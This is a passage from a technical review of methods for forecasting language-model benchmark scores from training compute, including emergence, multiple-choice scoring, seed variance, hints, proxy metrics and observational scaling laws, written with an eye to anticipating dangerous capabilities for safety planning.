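Real attacks also depart from the formula because their steps may not be independent or equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in their own examples aren't independent. Differences in difficulty matter too. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, its average is about 90% per step. The formula then gives a 35% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 9%. If a later model solves the hard step, the chance jumps to about 90%, and the earlier average would have given little warning. Retries have the opposite effect, making success more likely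 than the formula predicts. At 80% per step, one independent second try at each failed step raises the chance of completing a ten-step task from 11% to 66%. A useful forecast has to track the hardest step and allow for retries.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many tests of knowledge use multiple-choice questions, which pose a different problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how researchers get from a model's loss to its accuracy on such questions. They found that accuracy depends on the probabilities the model gives to both the right answer and a few specific wrong answers.

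An invented example with two models and one four-option question shows how this works:

1. The researcher records each model's loss on the correct answer. It is 3.22 for the smaller model and 2.53 for the larger one, so the larger model is better.
2. Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns it into a probability. The smaller model gives the correct answer 4% and the larger one gives it 8%. Most of the remaining probability goes to text that isn't one of the options.
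3. The researcher discards everything except the four options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The smaller model gave each wrong option 2%, so the correct one now has 4 parts in 10, or 40%. The larger model gave one wrong option 10% and the other two 1% each, so the correct one has 8 parts in 20, which is again 40%.
4. The model scores a point if the correct option has the highest probability. The smaller model scores one and the larger model scores zero.

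The probability of the correct answer doubled, but the score fell from one to zero because a single wrong option became more probable than the correct one. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answer would not have predicted this drop.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of openly available models on twelve benchmarks, including sets of questions on virology and computer security. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the result and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the loss on the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the loss to a probability did not change the correlations, because it kept the models in the same order. Rescaling that probability to count only the available answer options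 reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

This result weakens one of the remedies from 2023. The earlier paper had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. But the Brier score uses the rescaled probabilities, so most of the loss of correlation has already happened. The later study found that the Brier score did not restore the correlation, which means a score can improve smoothly and still be hard to predict.

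Adding more questions to the test doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts in probability from one wrong option to another don't cancel out. Their effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think this may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The largest models in the study had about 13 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for frontier models. The problem is also limited to multiple-choice tests, which include many tests of dangerous knowledge but not tests where an agent tries to break into a practice system.

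### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

Some jumps remain even when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, and compared their losses with their results on twelve benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar set of Chinese exams, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Models of different sizes started to improve at the same loss.

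Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. On a four-option question, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's output depends on the question, so only a score below 0.75 counts as ability, and the models scored below 0.75 only after the loss passed the 2.2 threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the Brier plots in the 2023 paper have the same flaw and that only the largest LaMDA model in them did better than guessing.

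This is good evidence against the claim that scoring explains every jump, but it has gaps. Du and colleagues didn't apply continuous measures to the mathematics problems, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the jump there. The exam results may partly reflect the ability to handle the test format as well as knowledge. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute the jump on MMLU to a model learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If they are right, a model may have the knowledge before its score shows it, and a developer could find it earlier by asking in a different way.

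A developer that knew the loss threshold at which an ability appears could estimate which of its planned models would cross it, but it learns the threshold only after a model crosses it. Du and colleagues note that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. A developer can't tell whether there are more from a smooth loss curve with no jumps so far.

A model may also be too small for a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and offers it as a counterexample to the idea that emergence is a mirage. This result proves that real jumps can exist, but nobody has shown that hacking or virology involves a jump of this kind.

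### Identical training, different abilities

Nearly all of these plots show only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but a researcher following a single seed across sizes could see either steady improvement or a sudden jump. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not caused it.

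The same split appeared in a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Repeated pretraining would have cost too much, so the researchers reset the last part of the network to random values 80 times and continued training on news text, with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. In the version with 500 million parameters, some runs scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at chance or better. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored at about chance or better. The training losses of the 80 smaller models formed a single smooth cluster, so they did not show that there were two groups.

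Chance could thus explain some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. Suppose the probability that a training run produces some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model per size has a 23% chance of seeing three failures followed by a success, which would look like emergence even though the probability rose steadily.

The evidence for this variation comes from tiny networks and partly reset small ones, and in the Qwen experiment the larger model was the more consistent one. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check whether its dangerous abilities vary in the same way. If they do, a failed test on last year's model is weaker evidence about the next one than it seems, because the earlier run may have failed to learn the skill by chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting separately how likely a run is to learn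 the skill and how well a run that learns it will perform. A developer could estimate both from many small runs, provided that some of them learn the skill.

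## How accurately can small models predict the scores of a larger one?

While GPT-4 was in training, OpenAI forecast both its loss and its ability to write code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made the loss forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It used a short version of the loss formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor, written as E in the longer formula.

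For the coding forecast, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function, and tested models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model makes many attempts at each problem, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

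−(average log pass rate) = α / C^k

The constants α and k are positive, so the right side shrinks towards zero as compute grows, and the pass rates approach 100%.

An average of logarithms differs from the average score that benchmark tables report. Suppose a model passes one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%, because a very low pass rate has a large negative logarithm. OpenAI's measure therefore depends heavily on the harder problems, and a developer can't convert it into an average score without knowing how much difficulty varies within the group.

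The method also requires every small model to solve every problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them, and forecast GPT-4's performance on each group separately. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The omission of the hardest problems matters for safety planning because a dangerous ability that small models completely lack resembles those problems, and the method could not forecast it.

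OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend reversed. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, which did well.

OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. Registration matters because a researcher who already knows the result can pick a formula that happens to fit it, even without meaning to.

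*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later applied the same kind of law to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. As k increased, the exponent on compute rose from 0.12 to 0.38. At the lower exponent, ten times the compute removes 24% of the part of the negative log pass rate that compute can reduce, and at the higher one it removes 58%. The choice of k also affects how predictable the score is, but a safety forecast should set k to the number of attempts a real attacker could make, rather than the number that gives the neatest curve.

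### From compute to loss to score

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast the score on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark of difficult science questions, in two steps. It related training compute to the loss on the correct answer, then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made this approach cheaper and tried it on eight benchmarks:

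1. They trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size.
2. For each benchmark, they measured the loss on the text of the correct answer and divided it by the answer's length in bytes, which reduces the effect of the tokenizer.
3. They fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to this task loss and used it to predict the large model's task loss from its size and training data.
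4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 results from the small models at different points in their training: accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0))).
5. They put the predicted loss into this curve to get the predicted accuracy.

In the S-shaped curve, L is the task loss, b is the accuracy of a model that only guesses, a is the total possible rise in accuracy, L0 is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so the curve also has to account for any changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found hard to predict.

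The targets were two models from the openly published OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets. The largest small model took about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter target and 1/200 of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter target.

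The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On four benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU, the errors for both targets were below 2 points. The worst result was on ARC-Challenge, where the forecast was too low by about 17% of the true score. On a hacking test, underestimating the score would be the dangerous error.

An error in the loss forecast matters more where the S-shaped curve is steep. Take an invented four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = −10 and L0 = 0.8. If the predicted loss is 1.20 and the true loss is 1.16, the predicted accuracy is 26.3% and the true accuracy is 27.0%. If the predicted loss is 0.80 and the true loss is 0.76, the accuracies are 62.5% and 69.9%. The same 0.04 error in loss makes the accuracy forecast wrong by less than one percentage point on the flat part of the curve and by more than seven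 on the steep part, so the forecast is least reliable while an ability is improving fastest.

A developer can tell in advance which benchmarks are likely to be hard to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each benchmark varied over the last ten saved versions of a small model. Benchmarks whose loss varied more also had larger errors when accuracy was predicted from loss, with a correlation of 0.82. Forecasts are also less accurate when a benchmark has few questions. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, was hard to forecast under most versions of the method, and the hacking test that OpenAI built for Astra used only 20 flaws.

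### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good, because any error in forecasting it carries over into the score. The researchers, who worked at Apple, related accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy corrected for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). On a four-option test, a score of 40% becomes a Q of 20%. The formula has the same shape as OpenAI's, but Krajewski and colleagues took the logarithm of the average score, which avoids the trouble caused by individual problems that a model never solves.

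Suppose α is 0.25 and a model has a Q of 30%. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by 1.78. Q is then 2% with a hundredth of the compute, 12% with a tenth, 51% with ten times as much and 68% with a hundred times. With only two constants, the formula makes Q rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. When the team compared methods on the same models, their law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

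Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, without first predicting the loss, their average errors exceeded 30 points. The teams used different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues also tested theirs under easier conditions. They kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed at 20, excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and extrapolated over a much smaller gap in compute. These results don't show which approach is better for a frontier model. A developer could test both on its previous large model, whose scores it already knows.

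Both approaches depend on the training data staying the same. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. So a developer that puts more code into its large run than into its small ones can't rely on a curve fitted to the small runs to forecast hacking skill.

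### Grouping questions by difficulty

The questions in one benchmark don't all improve at the same rate, so a single curve may fit none of them well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, dealt with this by sorting the questions before forecasting. The researchers, at ByteDance, had each small model answer every question 100 times. This gave them a list of pass rates for each question, from the smallest model to the largest. A clustering program then put questions with similar lists into the same group, and the researchers fitted a curve to each group:

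score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b control how the score rises with compute, and c keeps it below 100%, since some questions have ambiguous or wrong answers. Xu and colleagues discarded groups whose scores hardly rose or whose curves levelled off too low. They forecast the scores of the remaining groups and averaged them, giving larger groups more weight. They then converted this average into a score for the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve calibrated on existing models.

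Grouping also reduces the problem with OpenAI's use of logarithms. If all the questions in a group are about equally hard, the average of the logarithms of their pass rates is nearly the same as the logarithm of their average pass rate.

Xu and colleagues used eight models to forecast the scores of a ninth, which had 70 billion parameters. The average error over eight benchmarks was 1.6 points and the largest was 2.7. On the same models, the average error was 5.3 points for a two-step method based on general loss and 5.0 for a version of OpenAI's pass-rate method. Xu and colleagues' method was less accurate when it used groups from the ordinary models to forecast the scores of a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, with an average error of 3.1 points and a largest error of 8.1.

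The final conversion is the weakest part for safety purposes. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, only 53% of the questions belonged to predictable groups. Xu and colleagues inferred the score on the rest from how scores on the two kinds of question were related in existing models. For many benchmarks, they could calibrate this relation on Qwen2-72B, a model about as large as the target. A developer training the strongest model so far has no equally strong model to calibrate on. The new model might suddenly do well on the unpredictable questions while improving as expected on the predictable ones.

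The same team found cases in which general loss predicted scores poorly. At equal training loss, small models sometimes outscored larger ones, and models trained with a constant learning rate outscored those whose learning rate fell during training. This conflicts with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data have equal ability when their loss is equal. Part of the conflict may arise because training loss can also reflect memorisation.

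### Forecasts that need the start of the run

Some newer methods use results from the early part of the large run itself. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of fitting a formula to each task. Their training data came from 144 openly published training runs and their scores on 66 tasks. A developer trains the new model for the first 20% of the planned run, then gives the network the scores so far and the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens in a test text. For each task, the network estimates the scores that the finished model has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

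The average error was 2.0 points. An S-shaped curve had an error of 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The range between the 10% and 90% estimates contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the intended 80%.

Ranges like this are more useful for planning than single numbers, but Hu and colleagues mainly tested the range as a whole, while safety teams worry most about scores above the top of it. Most of their test models had 1 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks were classification tasks. The prediction would also come too late in the earlier example, where training takes five months and safeguards work takes eight, because it would arrive only four months before training ends.

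Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that can't yet solve a problem. They give the model an expert's solution instead of having it generate one. At each token, they measure how well the model's prediction agrees with the expert, for example whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They then average these results over the solution, sometimes giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's prediction is uncertain. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting them give 80 proxies for the score. A model that always fails may still predict parts of the solution well, so a proxy can rise while the score stays at zero.

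To test this, Patel and colleagues took saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 steps of its training and forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. For each of ten fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose the proxy that extrapolated best within the early data. The proxy forecasts were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute. On OpenBookQA, however, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on compute was almost exactly right.

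On harder problems, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy but not the score. They also followed one model through its training, and haven't shown that proxies from small models can forecast a larger model's score. Small models did succeed at the simpler task of ranking 25 training datasets by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would perform after training on them. The small models had 4 million to 90 million parameters, and the best proxy put more than 85% of the dataset pairs in the right order.

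### Abilities that the small models don't have yet

A curve fitted to small models' scores can't predict a larger model's score if every small model scores zero. One remedy is to have the model attempt each problem repeatedly until it succeeds, a method that *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) calls PassUntil. A model that solves a problem about once in 100,000 attempts has a pass rate of about 0.001%. A forecaster can fit a power law to rates this low long before an ordinary test would detect any ability. The paper reports accurate forecasts for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

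The coding forecast was less accurate for a second series of models, though it improved when the researchers estimated each problem separately. The pass rate also didn't measure skill on some problems, where small and large models succeeded about equally often because random tokens were sometimes right.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for realistic attacks. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), one attempt by a frontier model at a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. At those prices, the roughly 3,000 attempts at the ten-step attack described earlier would cost $9 million to $15 million. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they would need more attempts.

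In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than guessing at a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. Fine-tuning made the jump in performance appear at a smaller scale. They fit a formula for how this jump moves with the number of examples, and used it to estimate the scale at which models without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

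"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on which large open models had already improved suddenly. In some cases, the method could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range is short for planning, since the forecast wouldn't cover a developer's next run if it used ten times the compute of its largest existing model.

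Van Adrichem and colleagues extended the distance by helping the model during the test. In the simplest version, they put the beginning of a worked solution into the prompt and vary how much of it the model sees. This amount is the hint level, H. Models that score zero without help begin to succeed as H rises, and larger models need smaller hints. The researchers fit a single S-shaped curve to compute and hints together:

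score = B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−(uC + vH + w)))

A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, C is the logarithm of compute in this formula, and u, v and w are fitted constants. The researchers also set a minimum score so that the curve can stay flat before an ability appears. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they enter its compute and set H to zero.

In the most striking test, the researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. This test used a stronger form of help, in which a more capable model that could see the worked solution influenced the choice of each token. A curve fitted to the same small models' scores without help was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after the researchers added models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. Across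 several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The accuracy of these predictions depended on repeated training runs. The average error on the GSM8K series was 3.3 points with several random seeds for most compute levels, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each level. Zhao and colleagues also found that whether a small model learns a skill can depend on chance. A developer that wants such forecasts will have to train each small model several times.

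The main comparison leaves out families in which even the largest model scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues considered those forecasts trivial. But a safety team needs these cases to learn how often the method predicts a dangerous ability that doesn't appear. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could also work for agents, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they haven't tested this on dangerous tasks. To try it, a developer would first need experts to produce a complete successful attack or laboratory plan.

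### Tasks without a clear trend

All these methods need something that changes regularly with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a task's scores do so. They used results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested models of different sizes on 46 established tasks, and plotted accuracy against loss for each one. A task counted as predictable if its accuracy closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

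accuracy = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed this test. On the other 28, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

Even an apparently clear trend could depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

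How researchers set up a test also mattered. Two research groups trained models on some of the same data and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. Another benchmark, Social IQa, had incorrect answer labels in one version of the testing software, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left it out of their analysis. A developer could avoid some of these problems by using exactly the same test for every model in its series.

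A fair objection to the 39% figure is that it comes from small models and older tasks. The comparison between the two groups supports this objection. In one group's results, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because the group's models, with at most 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend became clearer with a wider range. Krajewski and colleagues likewise found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Poor training settings may add to the irregularity. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues argue that score forecasts have the same tuning problems as loss forecasts, and that these problems compound over several stages of training.

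The definition of "predictable" is also strict. A task whose accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply counts as unpredictable, although the S-shaped curve of Bhagia and colleagues might fit it once the rise has begun. So a well-equipped developer could probably forecast more than 39% of tasks with today's methods.

But the objection doesn't help much with dangerous abilities. A developer wants to forecast these because its current models are still bad at them, and even a large current model may be too weak at such tasks for a trend to be visible. The more successful studies also removed some difficult cases. OpenAI left out the hardest coding problems, Bhagia and colleagues left out two noisy benchmarks, and Krajewski and colleagues ignored runs close to chance. Their errors of 2 to 4 points are for tasks that already show a usable trend, so a developer has to find out whether its own hacking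 or biology test shows one too.

### The results side by side

In the table, the compute gap is the target model's compute divided by the compute of the largest model, or the latest point in training, that the forecaster used.

| Method | Year | Target model | Compute gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for pass rates (OpenAI) | 2023 | GPT-4 | at least 1,000 | small in most of six difficulty groups |
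| Compute to loss to score (Bhagia and colleagues) | 2024 | 7 and 13 billion parameters | about 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | 2024 | larger open models | up to 4 | accurate in some cases about whether the ability appears |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | 2025 | up to 17 billion parameters | up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average |
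| Grouping by difficulty (Xu and colleagues) | 2025 | 70 billion parameters | eight smaller models, no ratio stated | 1.6 points on average, 2.7 at most |
| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | 2026 | mostly up to 1 billion parameters | up to 5, within one run | 2.0 points on average |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | 2026 | 7 billion parameters | about 18, within one run | 2.4 points on average |
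| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 2026 | 25 billion parameters | 1,000 | under 3 points on one benchmark |

The method with the smallest error in the table isn't necessarily the best, because the forecasters faced different problems. Predicting across a gap of 18 is easier within one training run than between models of different sizes, since the network's design and training data stay the same. The benchmarks also differ in how much their scores could change. If a score rises only from 80% to 83%, a forecaster who predicts no change is wrong by 3 points. The same error is far more impressive on a test where the small models scored almost zero and the large one scored 26%.

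The researchers also differed in how much they knew when they chose their methods. OpenAI registered its coding forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training. Bhagia et al. and Xu et al. each compared several versions of their methods on the target models, so the best version may be less accurate for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

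## What can be predicted from models that already exist?

An observational scaling law is a relation fitted to existing models, without training new ones. Companies and universities have released hundreds of models whose benchmark scores anyone can look up, so both developers and outsiders such as regulators can use such a law. A developer could instead train a series of small models, but this costs money, and the results apply only to that developer's way of training.

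Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same training compute, so plotting models' scores against compute and drawing one curve through the points works badly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to put models from different developers on a common scale.

### From many benchmarks to a few abilities

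Their method relies on the fact that benchmark scores tend to rise together. A model that does well on exam questions usually does well on school mathematics too, so a few numbers can summarise many scores. The method has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
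2. Extract the common factors. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one of them alone for nearly 80%. That one is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The other two give more weight to reasoning and to programming.
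3. Relate compute to the factors within each family: S = θ log C + ν. Here S is the model's level on a factor, C is training compute, θ is the family's rate of improvement and ν is its starting level.
4. Relate the factors to the new task with an S-shaped curve, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α))), where βS stands for a weighted sum of the three factors. The constants α and β are the same for all families, so every model that has taken the test helps to fit them.

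Here is an invented example in which a model's score depends only on its level on the general factor, S. In one family, S is 1.0 at 10^23 FLOP and rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. On a new hacking test, the fitted curve is score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4S − 8))). The family's models score 2% at 10^23 FLOP, 12% at 10^24 and 50% at 10^25. A less efficient family, whose S is 0.25 lower at the same compute, scores 27% at 10^25 FLOP and needs about three times as much compute to match the first family.

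### How well it predicted stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. For the arithmetic tasks, they used a quarter of that compute limit because some of the 47 models were already nearly perfect. With so many models on the plot, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The method could often predict where scores would rise using models that scored only slightly above chance, and it did much better than predictions from compute alone.

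They also registered their forecasts in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, by publishing their formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked the forecasts against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found them still accurate.

The results on agents are closer to what a safety team cares about. Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top tenth of the models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and accurately predicted their scores from models that did much worse. Programming skill was one of the best predictors. The result is encouraging, but it rests on three scores from two models.

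In these tests, the researchers predicted a strong model's score on a new task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, a limitation they explained in a later revision. A developer doesn't have those scores before training, so it has to forecast them from compute with step 3, and any error carries over into step 4. In the invented example, an error of 0.25 in the factor changes the forecast from 50% to 27%. Step 3 also requires earlier models from the same family, and a developer that changes its training recipe is in effect starting a new family.

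The method is easier to use once pretraining is over. One attempt at a realistic hacking exercise can cost thousands of dollars, while ordinary benchmarks are cheap, so a developer could run the benchmarks on its new model and use the scores to estimate how it would do on the exercise. The developer would also have to run the exercise on some existing models to fit the curve, but perhaps not on many. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how much two prompting techniques would help, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same results as 47. However, some of the existing models must succeed occasionally, and they might all fail if the attack is hard enough.

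### Forecasting a model that nobody has trained

Other researchers have made the forecast from compute directly. In a 2024 paper, David Owen related benchmark scores to compute with the same curve for all families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, point out that this makes the law less accurate but more widely applicable, since it needs no information about the family. Their own method is a compromise. It usually needs one smaller model from the family, and it forecasts a larger one that doesn't exist yet:

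skill = α + b log N + c log D + d (log N × log D)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each family has its own α for each skill, which accounts for differences in data quality and post-training, while b, c and d are the same for all families. Separating N from D is useful because their relative importance varies by skill. In Maia Polo and colleagues' data, reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended on both.

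In tests on 12 benchmarks with models from 30 families, the method's errors were mostly similar to or smaller than those of the alternatives. The method also predicted the programming scores of the Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters with decent accuracy when fitted without them.

This is probably the most practical version for a developer whose next model is a larger copy of its last one. But if the developer has also improved its data and reinforcement learning, the old model's α no longer applies, and nobody can measure the new α until a model has been trained with those improvements.

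### The best score that a budget can buy

A safety team that hopes to make an inability argument wants to know the highest score the model could plausibly reach, which an average doesn't show. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper limit in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 evaluations, roughly 2,000 of which they ran themselves. Many of the models shared the same pretrained model and differed only in how people modified it afterwards.

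For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute so that about 98% of models fell below it. They penalised the curve 49 times as heavily for being one point below a model's score as for being one point above it. They used the 98% line instead of the record score because leaderboards contain many odd results.

They then tested whether the limit stays the same as methods improve. They divided the leaderboard's models, which ran from mid-2022 to March 2025, into four periods, fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. In the table, a limit is stable if the share of newer models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

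| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Limit over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | logic and language puzzles | 70% | stable |
| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult exam questions | 56% | stable |
| MuSR | reasoning about short stories | 54% | stable |
| IFEval | following checkable instructions | 83% | less stable, mainly in the earliest comparison |
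| MATH Level 5 | hard mathematics problems | 54% | rose |

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics over the period their data covers, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold the number of parameters fixed rather than the compute, so they can rise even where the limit for a given amount of compute is stable, for instance because developers train small models on more text.

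It therefore matters a great deal whether a dangerous ability behaves like MMLU-Pro or like MATH. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in mathematics. A program can also check whether an agent has broken into a practice system, so the limit for hacking may move as the limit for mathematics did. The limit for factual knowledge of virology may be steadier, but Zhang and colleagues did not test hacking or virology.

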